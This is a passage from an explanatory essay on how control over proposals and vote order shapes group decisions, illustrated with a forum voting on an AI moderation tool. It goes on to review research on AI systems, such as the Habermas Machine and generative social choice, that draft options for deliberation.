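Even with random selection, moderators and balanced briefings, the organiser still picks the subject, appoints the advisory committee and decides which disagreements the experts should represent. Fishkin requires people with opposing interests to approve the briefing, which makes crude propaganda difficult. However, a briefing can be balanced only between the positions that somebody has thought to include. If the forum's committee consists of three supporters of Hide and three of Flag, they may write a fair briefing on how the tool should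 treat suspect posts that gives participants no case for switching it off.

Participants can raise the missing option themselves, and a good moderator will let them, but a Deliberative Poll's questionnaire has no place for it. An assembly can recommend it if its terms of reference allow. Ireland's Constitutional Convention (2012–2014) received eight topics from parliament and was free to add others. Its members added two: reform of the lower house, and economic and social rights.

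## The case that power lies in choosing the proposals

Riker's doubts about voting led him to study how politicians win without changing anyone's mind. In the 1980s he named this skill heresthetic, from a Greek word for choosing, to distinguish it from rhetoric, which changes what people want. Heresthetic rearranges the choice so that the same preferences produce a different result. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, a paper on the design of the US presidency in 1787, Riker noted that complicated situations offer an enormous range of alternatives, and that often none would beat all the others.

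On this view, the forum's members may deliberate well, vote freely and count the votes accurately, and still end up with what the moderators wanted. The moderators can keep an issue from coming up, offer one proposal with an unattractive default as the only alternative, order the votes, split their opponents' votes among similar options, or choose which question members vote on.

### Issues that never come up

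Around 1960, American social scientists disagreed about who ran the country's towns. Sociologists kept finding that a few people did, while political scientists found that power was widely spread. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that the political scientists had seen only one face, the power to win open disputes. A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they described the other as "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues", which powerful people can do by influencing a community's values and procedures.

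The blog post *bacharach and baratz two faces of power* (2007) summarises one of Bachrach and Baratz's examples. A professor plans to raise an issue at a meeting but stays silent at the last moment, because the issue may have little support, the existing structures would make it nearly impossible to deal with, and raising it could harm the professor's interests. The minutes would therefore record no dispute over the issue.

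Suppose the forum's moderators require 20 signatures for a proposal about the AI tool but none for a proposal about page layout. In a year, members get their way in 30 votes on layout, and no vote is held on the tool. A researcher who counted votes would conclude that the members run the forum.

Counting votes can also make moderators look more powerful than they are. Moderators whose proposals all pass may dominate the members, or they may propose only what the members already accept. Bachrach and Baratz make this point about an American president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass.

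It is hard to study something that did not happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the idea of a nondecision mixes up issues that somebody covertly suppresses with those that go unraised because of a community's general bias. This difference affects investigations of a forum, because a thread that a moderator deletes may leave a log entry, while there is no record of one that a member decided not to start.

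### A single offer and a bad default

An issue that does come up may reach the members as a single proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models communities in which officials propose a budget and residents accept or reject it. If residents reject it, spending goes to a default set by law. The officials want as much spending as possible, perhaps because they believe in the service they run. Only they may propose a budget, so residents can't hold out for the one they like best.

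The forum could face the same kind of choice about what percentage of reported posts the tool may hide without a moderator's review. Let m be the median member's favourite percentage, s the moderators' favourite and q the default, and suppose that each member prefers whichever option is closer to their own favourite. If q is below m and s is above it, the moderators can obtain

min(s, 2m − q)

which means s or 2m − q, whichever is smaller.

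Suppose the median member's favourite is m = 50, the proposer's is s = 100 and the default is q = 20, so that 2m − q = 80. The median member is 30 points from both 20 and 80, and so is indifferent between them. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes for the proposal. Everyone whose favourite is above 50 prefers 80, because 50 is halfway between the two options, and with the median member they make a majority. A proposal of 82 would move the halfway point to 51 and lose the median member's vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain that an option loses to everything between itself and its mirror image on the other side of the median. If the default were 45, its mirror image would be 55, and no higher proposal could pass.

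| Default | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | The median member is 50 points from both, so the moderators get their favourite |
| 20 | 80 | The median member is 30 points from both |
| 45 | 55 | The median member is 5 points from both |
| 50 | 50 | The default is the median member's favourite |
| 60 | 60 | A majority would reject anything higher |

A bad default gives the moderators power because members who reject their proposal are left with the default. At 80 the median member is no better off than at 20, and members who wanted less than 50 are worse off than they would have been without a vote. A rule that started the tool at 45 would take part of the decision away from the members but still leave most of them better off, because the moderators could then get only 55. Romer and Rosenthal found the same apparent paradox in taxation, where voters may do better if officials can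 raise some tax without asking them.

They drew a similar lesson about "sunset" laws, under which a programme ends unless the legislature renews it. If most people want to keep the programme, the threat of losing it helps whoever writes the renewal, even though the law is meant to restrain officials. Moderators would have the same advantage in a forum that had to vote each year to keep the tool or else have no spam filter. Moderators who also write the default are in a stronger position than the officials in the model, who cannot change it.

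The formula holds only if members care about distance alone. Romer and Rosenthal's own argument is more general, and in it the median voter doesn't always decide the result. In one of their examples, three residents vote on replacing a bridge, and the decisive voter changes several times as the old bridge's quality improves. If the old bridge is bad enough, the officials can win approval for a new one so expensive that all three residents would rather spend less.

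Oregon later provided a test of the 1978 model, which predicts that officials get less when the default is better for voters. School districts there could spend a certain amount without asking voters. This default was based on the district's spending in 1916, with 6% added each year, and in many districts it was zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept the default at no less than the previous year's budget, without adjusting for inflation. Consistent with the model, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the default.

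The 1978 officials also know exactly what voters will accept, but the setter in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) does not. A setter with only one attempt must choose between a modest proposal that is sure to pass and an ambitious one that passes only if voters are keen. If keen voters would accept a change more than twice as large as lukewarm voters would, but voters are sufficiently unlikely to be keen, the setter does better by keeping the right to come back with another proposal.

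### The order of the votes

When several options remain, somebody has to decide the order in which members vote on them. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes two common methods. The US Congress and the British parliament use the amendment procedure, in which members vote between two options, then between the winner and the next option. France, Germany and Spain use the successive procedure, which takes the options one at a time and adopts the first one that a majority prefers to all the remaining options.

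Under the successive procedure, the order of votes can defeat a Condorcet winner. Flag is the Condorcet winner under the original rankings of Ana (Hide, Flag, Off), Ben (Flag, Off, Hide) and Chloe (Off, Flag, Hide). A moderator who wants Off can put Flag to the vote first. It fails because only Ben prefers it to both other options. Hide fails next because Ben and Chloe prefer Off, which then wins by default. If the moderator had started with Hide, Flag would have won.

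The amendment procedure prevents this if everyone votes sincerely, but only where there is a Condorcet winner, which is rare when options differ in two or more ways. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied options that are points in a space of two or more dimensions, with voters who prefer whichever point is closer to their favourite. He proved that unless some point is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. If voters are sincere, a setter who knows their preferences can therefore bring about any outcome, even one that everyone likes less than some other available policy. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

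The forum can reach such a policy in three votes. Suppose it has to set the percentage of reported posts that the tool may hide on its own and the percentage of the tool's decisions that a moderator rechecks. Ana's favourite policy is 60% and 40%, Ben's is 50% and 58%, and Chloe's is 40% and 40%. The table gives the straight-line distance from each member's favourite to each policy, so a smaller number means that the member likes the policy more.

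| Policy (hide, recheck) | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Vote against the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 46 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 11.7 | Starting point |
| 50, 35 | 11.2 | 23.0 | 11.2 | Wins 2–1 (Ana and Chloe) |
| 31, 46 | 29.6 | 22.5 | 10.8 | Wins 2–1 (Ben and Chloe) |
| 70, 67 | 28.8 | 21.9 | 40.4 | Wins 2–1 (Ana and Ben) |

All three members like the final policy less than the compromise they started with, although each change had a majority behind it.

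Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four options. In the forum's terms, Dina, Emil and Farah are choosing among four drafts of the tool's rules, labelled w, x, y and z. Dina ranks them z, w, x, y, from best to worst. Emil ranks them x, y, z, w, and Farah ranks them y, z, w, x. A moderator who has no vote ranks them w, x, y, z. The default is z, the moderator's last choice.

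| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| y against z | y wins 2–1 (Emil and Farah) |
| x against y | x wins 2–1 (Dina and Emil) |
| w against x | w wins 2–1 (Dina and Farah) |
| z against w | z wins 3–0 |
| y against w | y wins 2–1 (Emil and Farah) |
| z against x | z wins 2–1 (Dina and Farah) |

The moderator proposes y, then x, then w. If members vote for the option they prefer in each contest, all three proposals pass and the forum ends up with w. All three members rank w below z, the draft they already had.

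### Members who look ahead

Members can defend themselves if the moderator has to announce the whole list in advance. In the last vote, w would beat x but lose to y or z. If y has already replaced z, a vote for x is in effect a vote for w. Emil and Farah prefer y to w, so they reject x and then w, and the forum ends up with y.

The moderator can do better by listing x first and then y. If x passes, it will beat y in the second vote, and if x fails, y will beat z. Members who look ahead therefore treat the first vote as a choice between x and y, even though the ballot is between x and z. Dina and Emil prefer x to y, so x passes the first vote and survives the second.

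No fixed list can produce w. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that, if voters look ahead, a setter with a fixed agenda can't obtain any option that the default "covers". The default covers an option if a majority prefers the default to that option and everything that beats the default also beats that option. Here z covers w, because z beats w 3–0, and y, the only draft that beats z, also beats w. An earlier version of their paper, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), concluded that the rules for constructing an agenda limit what majorities can achieve.

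### A moderator who adapts

A fixed list also limits the moderator. Ali and colleagues instead let the agenda setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Everyone knows how many votes remain, and nobody can make binding promises. We can therefore predict the result by working backwards from the last vote. The table shows which draft the forum will end up with, given the current draft and the number of votes left.

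| Draft in place | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With one vote left, the moderator proposes the draft they like best among those that will pass: y if z is in place, x if y is in place, or w if x is in place. Suppose z is in place with two votes left, and the moderator proposes y. If members reject y, they will get it in the final vote anyway. If they accept it, the final vote will give them x. Dina and Emil prefer x to y, so y passes with Dina's support, although she ranks it last.

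With three votes left, rejecting y leads to x, and accepting it leads to w. Dina and Farah prefer w to x, so they vote for y, then for x, and finally for w. These are the same proposals that trapped members who didn't look ahead. All three would be better off rejecting everything and keeping z, but Emil and Farah would break any agreement to do so at the last vote, because they prefer y to z.

The moderator can do this because the example meets a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every option other than the setter's favourite, there must be another that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. In the example, y improves on z, x improves on y, and w improves on x. If the condition holds, the setter gets their favourite from any default, given enough rounds. With a finite list of options, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough,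 so three are enough for four drafts. If it fails, the setter can't reach their favourite from some defaults.

The condition fails in the earlier example of a single percentage. From a default of 20, the moderators get 80 in one vote, and further votes don't help them because no majority will go higher. With two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the setter's favourite lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' favourites. With three or more dimensions, and voters who judge proposals by distance from their own favourites, it almost always holds, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something far from all of them.

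A setter therefore has a reason to bundle issues. The forum's moderators could combine the percentage of hidden posts with rules on advertising and on the appointment of moderators, even if they were already happy with the existing rules on both. The setter can also bundle in money or favours. If the setter can freely redistribute benefits, three rounds are enough to win under simple majority rule, and the setter can still win under any rule that gives no single voter a veto.

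The setter also needs a deadline. Suppose voting instead continues until a proposal fails or the moderator chooses to stop. If y is in place, members will reject x, because the moderator would follow it with w and a majority prefers y to w. Starting from z, the moderator can therefore get only y. A closing date lets the moderator make a last offer that nobody, including the moderator, can reopen. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter may benefit from inventing an excuse to set a deadline when there isn't one.

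### Splitting a majority

Plurality voting gives moderators a simpler way to change the result. Among the 1,000 members whose ballots produced three different winners under three counting rules, Flag beats Hide 600–400 if those are the only options. Moderators who want Hide could replace Flag with two versions, one giving volunteers 12 hours to review each flagged post and the other giving them 24. If Flag's supporters split 320 to 280 between the two, Hide wins with 400 votes, although 600 members would prefer either version of Flag to Hide.

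The moderators could defend the longer ballot as offering more choice. The split could also happen by accident if two members post nearly the same idea in different words. Someone who asks a language model for alternatives can easily produce ten versions of one proposal.

Adding a duplicate proposal can also help its side. In a straight vote between Off and Hide, Off wins 600–400. Suppose the moderators add a slightly worse copy of Hide, which everyone ranks just below the original, and use the Borda count, which gives two points for first place and one for second. Off gets two points from each of 600 members, or 1,200. Hide gets two points from each of the other 400 and one from each of the 600, or 1,400, and wins. Merging similar proposals before the vote would prevent this, but it would give whoever merges them the power to decide which differences matter.

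### Premises or the conclusion

Even a yes-or-no decision leaves the agenda setter something to choose. Suppose everyone agrees that the forum should switch the tool off if and only if it hides too many harmless posts and the moderators could cope without it.

| | Hides too many harmless posts? | Could the moderators cope? | Switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
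| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

If the moderators put the two premises to a vote and apply the agreed rule, the tool is switched off. If they ask members only whether to switch it off, it stays on. The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and lawyers know it from courts where several judges decide a case together.

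People who think a community owes its members reasons may prefer to vote on the premises, since the result then comes with an explanation. But voting on the premises isn't always more accurate. Suppose three members each judge each premise correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right decision about 61% of the time, compared with about 49% for voting on the conclusion. If only one is true, the figures are about 83% and 89%.

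Voting on the premises also gives members a reason to misreport their beliefs. Ben wants to keep the tool, so he could deny that it hides too many harmless posts. That premise would then fail 2–1, and the tool would stay on.

### Disputed assumptions

Critics accept the theorems but doubt that real setters have so much freedom. In McKelvey's model, the setter knows everyone's preferences and can propose anything, and voters will accept even a tiny improvement. Feld and colleagues argue that moving a policy away from the centre of opinion usually takes an impractically long series of votes or wild jumps between proposals.

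Feld and colleagues measure the difficulty with a circle called the yolk. On a graph of two-dimensional policies, a median line has no more than half of the voters' favourites on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, no policy can beat that point. Otherwise, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches all of them. If the yolk's radius is r, one vote can move the policy at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. A fixed agenda can move it at most 4r further if voters look ahead. With three voters the yolk can be large, which helps to explain the huge jumps in the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe. Feld and colleagues expect it to be small in bigger groups.

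The 2r limit also applies to each step of an adaptive setter's plan, so a moderator facing 1,000 members might need more rounds than the members would tolerate. A ban on large policy changes slows the setter further. If r is 1 and no proposal may differ from the current policy by more than 6, a policy 10 from the centre can move outward by only about 0.6 in one vote. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the default in the last vote, so another option can win only by beating the default directly. In the example with four drafts, the moderator would end up with y under that rule.

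People also disagree about how often majorities cycle. Bredereck and colleagues found that, in real voting data, changing the order of votes could very rarely change the winner. Ingham thinks Mackie overstates the case against Riker, but also that cycles are a bigger problem for Riker's own model, which gives citizens a limited role, than for direct votes on policy. This dispute matters mainly for control over the order of votes. Even without a cycle, moderators can suppress an issue, offer only one proposal, split a majority, or choose whether people vote on the premises or the conclusion.

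Members may also know more than the models assume. Lupia (1992) studied referendums in which getting a proposal onto the ballot is costly, and voters are unsure what the setter wants but can learn from credible endorsements. These features help voters get what the majority wants under some conditions, but an organised minority still benefits under others. A forum member who hasn't studied a proposal can likewise ask which other members support it.

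The assumption of a single setter may be the weakest one for online communities, where anyone can usually post a counterproposal. If a member could add 50 to a choice between 20 and 80, 50 would beat both in pairwise votes. But the counterproposal helps only if it reaches the ballot, and a moderator or an AI model may control the shortlist. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to be the setter would bring results back to the median voter's favourite.

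Setters may also want what the members want. Moderators whose favourite is 50 would propose 50 even if a bad default let them get 80. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that such agreement might be uncommon even on elected boards, because people with a strong interest in the service are the ones willing to spend time and money on winning a seat. The forum's volunteer moderators also have a strong interest, since they have less work when the tool hides more posts by itself.

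## The case for AI that drafts the options

If much of the power lies in writing the proposals, a community could try to build them from what all its members say, but few volunteers have time for that. If each of the forum's 1,000 members wrote 65 words about the moderation tool, someone reading 240 words a minute would need about four and a half hours to read every comment once, before comparing them or drafting anything.

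A language model can do this reading far faster, and it can write options that no organiser had listed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses the Brexit referendum of 2016 to show how a fixed list can exclude options. Voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, so no intermediate option could win, however much support it might have had. A model can also estimate how each member would react to a new text, so it can write dozens of drafts and discard the weak ones before anyone has to read them.

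An AI that drafts the options between the discussion and the vote could address complaints from all the other groups. The ballot would no longer depend on what a few people happened to think of. A member who wrote one awkward paragraph could count for as much as one who wrote 40 polished posts. The moderators would no longer write the shortlist, although whoever runs the model could still bias it.

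### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced the best-known system of this kind in their 2024 paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas. It imitates a human mediator who talks to each side in private and then proposes something everyone might accept, so the members never talk to one another.

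Suppose five forum members use it to discuss the moderation tool. Each spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons. A language model reads the five texts and writes many candidate statements, for example 32, which combine the opinions in different ways. A second model, the personalised reward model, then uses each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into one ranking per member and counts the rankings like ballots, before any member has seen the candidates.

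The system uses rankings rather than adding up predicted scores, so a furious member gets no more weight than a mild one. Tessler and colleagues explain in their later assessment that adding up scores requires assuming that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and that it rewards people who exaggerate.

The system can count the rankings with the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and still produces a winner when there is a majority cycle. Suppose nine members are choosing among three drafts. Under Review, the tool hides a post until a moderator has looked at it. Under Appeal, the tool hides a post until its author objects. Under Spam, the tool may hide only spam.

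| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Review, Appeal, Spam |
| 3 | Appeal, Spam, Review |
| 2 | Spam, Review, Appeal |

Review beats Appeal 6–3, Appeal beats Spam 7–2, and Spam beats Review 5–4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from Review through Appeal to Spam has a strength of 6, while Spam's direct victory over Review has a strength of 5, so Review ranks ahead of Spam. Review also ranks ahead of Appeal and wins, because its direct victory over Appeal has a strength of 6 and Appeal's only chain to Review, through Spam, has a strength of 5. When three statements form a cycle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of the three victories.

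The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model produces easily. Splitting Flag into two versions no longer helps Hide, because each version still beats Hide 600–400. Adding a worse copy of Hide doesn't help Hide either, because Off beats both copies by the same margin. So nobody on the forum needs to merge similar proposals.

After this simulated election, the system shows the members several of the statements to rank, and the same counting rule picks a winner from their real rankings. Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the opinions, the winner and the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the winning revision. The round takes about 15 minutes. Members make the final choice, but only between texts the system has written. They can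 influence the wording through their critiques but can't put a rival text on the ballot.

### The 2024 experiments

The researchers tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

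That is a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no reliable difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

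The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system wrote some of the revisions without using the critiques. Participants ranked revisions higher when the system had used their critiques.

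The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so an 80–20 split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided.

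This comparison shows that the mediated procedure did more than exposure to other people's views alone did. It doesn't show that the procedure works better than a conversation, because the unmediated participants couldn't reply to one another. The AI may not have been essential, because the researchers found a similar convergence in the groups that preferred the human mediator's statement. They suggest that private mediation itself may be the cause.

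The revised statements gave minority opinions more than their share of weight, but participants' own views moved somewhat more towards the majority. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and used these to estimate how far each statement leaned towards either side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The estimated weight of their opinions was also 29% in the first statements and rose to 36% in the revised ones, presumably because members of the minority had more to criticise. Among the participants, the larger side grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20 to 26%.

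The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Over three weekly sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions, without the expert testimony that assemblies normally hear. On five questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements explained these shifts.

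### The authors' assessment in January 2026

The experiments used versions of Chinchilla, which was already dated in 2024. The researchers also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, with written instructions instead of special training, and it did worse. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training the reward model on people's actual preferences. They add that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to support for the statements. A forum that only asks a chatbot for a compromise therefore leaves out the simulated election, which seems to be the most important part.

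The simulated election can also be unfair in a way that is hard to notice. If the reward model predicts some members' preferences less accurately than others', their simulated ballots will be wrong more often. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings. They also acknowledge that the 2024 system did nothing to diversify its 32 drafts beyond ruling out exact repeats, so all of them could miss the same option.

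The experiments used deliberation groups of at most five people. With 1,000 people, a system that seeks the widest endorsement might produce a short, bland statement, and members would find it hard to check whether it reflected opinions anyone had expressed. Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. The system would first find common ground at 100 tables of ten people, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Members could inspect the statement at each stage.

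This would make errors easier to trace, but it would give power to whoever assigned the seats. If each stage followed its majority, a position could prevail with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine looks for compromises, so the danger should be smaller. Random seating would reduce it further.

A faster mediator doesn't reduce the members' own work. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives to do this for them.

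Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the result had political consequences. The system relies on members writing what they think, and those who use it repeatedly might learn which opinions shift the statement their way. Tessler and colleagues also don't want it to make binding decisions, and describe its statements as proposals for people to criticise, change and accept or reject. A useful statement might only record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give members an agenda for their next discussion.

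### Generative social choice

A single statement suits a group with common ground. If the forum has several camps, it may need a shortlist that represents each of them. Fish and colleagues developed a method for writing such a shortlist, as part of an approach they call generative social choice. They prove that a procedure is fair if a language model can answer certain questions perfectly, then test how well a real model answers them.

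The procedure relies on two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, the model must predict how a given person would rate a given statement. In a generative query, it is given a set of people and a number r, and must find the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. If r is 1, the statement needs a high rating from only one person. If r is the size of the whole set, the answer is the statement with the highest minimum rating, which may be a lowest common denominator. The model may choose any possible statement, not just one from a list.

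Suppose 100 forum members rate proposals from 0 to 6 to choose a shortlist of five. Twenty members give "Switch the tool off" a 6 and every proposal to keep the tool a 1 or less. The other 80 want to keep the tool and like several ways of doing so. If the forum picked the five proposals with the highest average ratings, all five might be proposals to keep the tool.

Fish and colleagues call their fairness condition balanced justified representation. The n members are divided among the k statements on a slate as equally as possible, so each statement here represents 100/5 = 20 people. A division is unfair if at least n/k people all rate the same statement at or above some level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level. A slate meets the condition if at least one such division is fair. The five statements that keep the tool fail, because the 20 opponents all give "Switch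 the tool off" a 6 and nothing on the slate more than a 1.

To build a fair slate, the procedure queries the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 members is as high as possible. It puts that statement on the slate, assigns it to the 20 members who rate it highest and sets them aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80 members, then 60, 40 and 20.

The procedure can't leave out the 20 opponents of the tool. At the start of the first round in which any of them receives a statement, all 20 are still waiting, so the model could choose "Switch the tool off", which 20 people rate at 6. Whatever it chooses must therefore also have 20 ratings of 6, and any opponent who receives it must have rated it 6. In this example, only a statement against the tool could satisfy an opponent, so the slate must contain one. That statement may still lose the final vote 80–20, but members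 will be able to vote on it.

The general guarantee ensures only that at least one member of such a group will get a statement they rate that highly, not that all 20 will. A group of 19 has no claim, however strongly its members agree. The length of the slate also determines how large a group must be. If the forum's 1,000 members want a shortlist of four, a group needs 250 people to claim a place, whereas 100 would be enough for a shortlist of ten. Whoever chooses the length can therefore shut out a minority without changing any proposals.

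### If the model makes mistakes

The proof assumes that the model puts people's ratings in the right order and finds the best of all possible statements. If the model wrongly predicts that ten of the tool's opponents would be happy with "Limit the tool's powers", it assigns them to that statement. The other ten are then too few to claim a statement of their own, and "Switch the tool off" may never reach the slate.

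Fish and colleagues tested the predictions with OpenAI's GPT-4o and an abortion survey of 100 US residents. Given a person's written answers and four of their ratings, the model predicted a fifth rating with an average error of 0.93 on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order about 87% of the time. The generative query is harder to test, because nobody can search every possible statement for the best one. A single prompt didn't work well, because the model's statements hardly changed with r. The researchers instead sorted people into clusters with similar views, had the model write a statement for each cluster, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

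Guaranteeing a fair slate is harder when a model can read only a few people's opinions at a time. Fish and colleagues prove that, with 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee one if each generative query covers at most 16 people. But the proof relies on contrived cases in which almost any small set of people has its own favourite statement. If opinions have more structure, random samples are very likely to produce a fair slate, and the samples needn't grow with the community.

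In August 2024, the researchers used the survey to produce five statements on abortion, and a new sample of 100 residents rated them. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The researchers had also asked GPT-4o for five statements without the elaborate procedure, and 78 people rated theirs that highly.

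The procedure therefore added only a little in this trial. The researchers also looked for groups of people who would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' slate and nine for the simple one, both well below the 20 needed to make a slate unfair. The fairness condition may be more useful as a test of any slate, whoever wrote it. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the model's, and adopting the slate only if none of the participants' statements would better serve everyone in a group large enough to make the slate unfair.

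### Drafting during a discussion

The Habermas Machine replaces conversation, but a community can also use AI drafts during a conversation. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tests a method called Dynamic Deliberation on an online platform. Between rounds of discussion, an AI model writes consensus statements and participants vote on them. The model then suggests points to focus on in the next round, so that participants can refine and extend their emerging agreement.

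The researchers found that this produced more nuanced conversations, and that participants preferred both the conversations and the outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views, which is encouraging because one might expect them to resent a search for middle ground. But a model that suggests what to discuss next also sets part of the agenda. If the forum's first round showed wide support for limiting the tool, the next might focus on which limits to adopt, leaving members who want to switch it off less chance to persuade others.

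### What governments use

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) shows how far practice is from these experiments. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, prepared the review with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that helped pay for it. The review covers 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the uses of AI into nine types. The most widespread are analysing what citizens write, answering their questions and translating. The OECD classes 32 of the cases as pilots or one-off projects. Its staff found the cases through desk research, so the figures describe only this collection, not governments' use of AI in general.

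In most of these projects, people still write the proposals. When the English city of Cambridge consulted residents about the design of its northern neighbourhoods in 2024, officials drafted five principles from a first round of suggestions and used an AI tool to analyse the comments. They estimated that the tool halved the time the analysis took. According to the OECD, the British government could save much more, since a consultation with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for about three months.

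The government's tool, Consult, sorts such responses into themes. In a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, it identified themes well and made reviewers less biased, but it had difficulty detecting when a theme was missing, and the analysts wanted more control over some steps. On the forum, such a tool might correctly sort 950 complaints about hidden posts and overlook 50 about something else. A human summary can omit those 50 too, but the tool's speed helps only if somebody uses some of the time saved to look for what it missed.

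### Finding agreement or writing it

Some supporters of AI in deliberation object to letting it write the options at all. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI helps people deliberate when it finds agreement among positions they have written, but risks deliberating for them when it generates a consensus statement. Polis, a platform where members vote on one another's statements, is closer to the approach the paper favours. On this view, a compromise is the group's own partly because its members worked it out, which they don't do if they only rank drafts.

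One reply is that members of the Habermas Machine's groups don't only rank drafts, but also give reasons at the start, criticise the result and can see their criticisms change it. Restricting AI to existing positions also brings back the problem of the missing option, since a group can't discover that it supports a compromise nobody has written. And a system that chooses which human statements to highlight still influences the agenda. These replies don't fully meet the objection, though, because a member who accepts a compromise in private hasn't had to answer an opponent. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that private mediation offers little chance to build trust or empathy. Members may need both when they have to live with the rule.

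The OECD raises a more practical worry, that AI-written consensus statements may offer "central options" that hide the complexity of a debate. The 2024 results on minorities are somewhat reassuring about small groups. A slate of statements is a better answer for large groups, because it doesn't require the camps to agree.

### People who stay away

Experiments like these can measure only the views of people who agreed to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked who would want to take part. They surveyed 1,850 adults chosen to resemble the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or aggregating opinions. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to people.

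When people did the task, 47.4% of responses showed interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share that expected a good deliberation fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. The drop was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or tended to attribute human qualities to it. Among the 761 people who firmly rejected at least one AI-run format, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI.

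For the forum, who stays away matters more than how many do. Its members are deciding what to do about an AI tool, and those who distrust AI are probably more likely to want it switched off. If an AI mediator drafted the options, the forum might lose many of the people who would have put switching it off on the ballot. No fairness condition can protect people who stay away, because such conditions cover only those who take part.

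The respondents judged short descriptions and didn't use an AI system, so experience might change their minds. Participants in the 2024 experiments often said they liked the process and had learned about other views, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a position. But they had already agreed to join a study, so we can't tell from their satisfaction whether someone who distrusts AI would try it.

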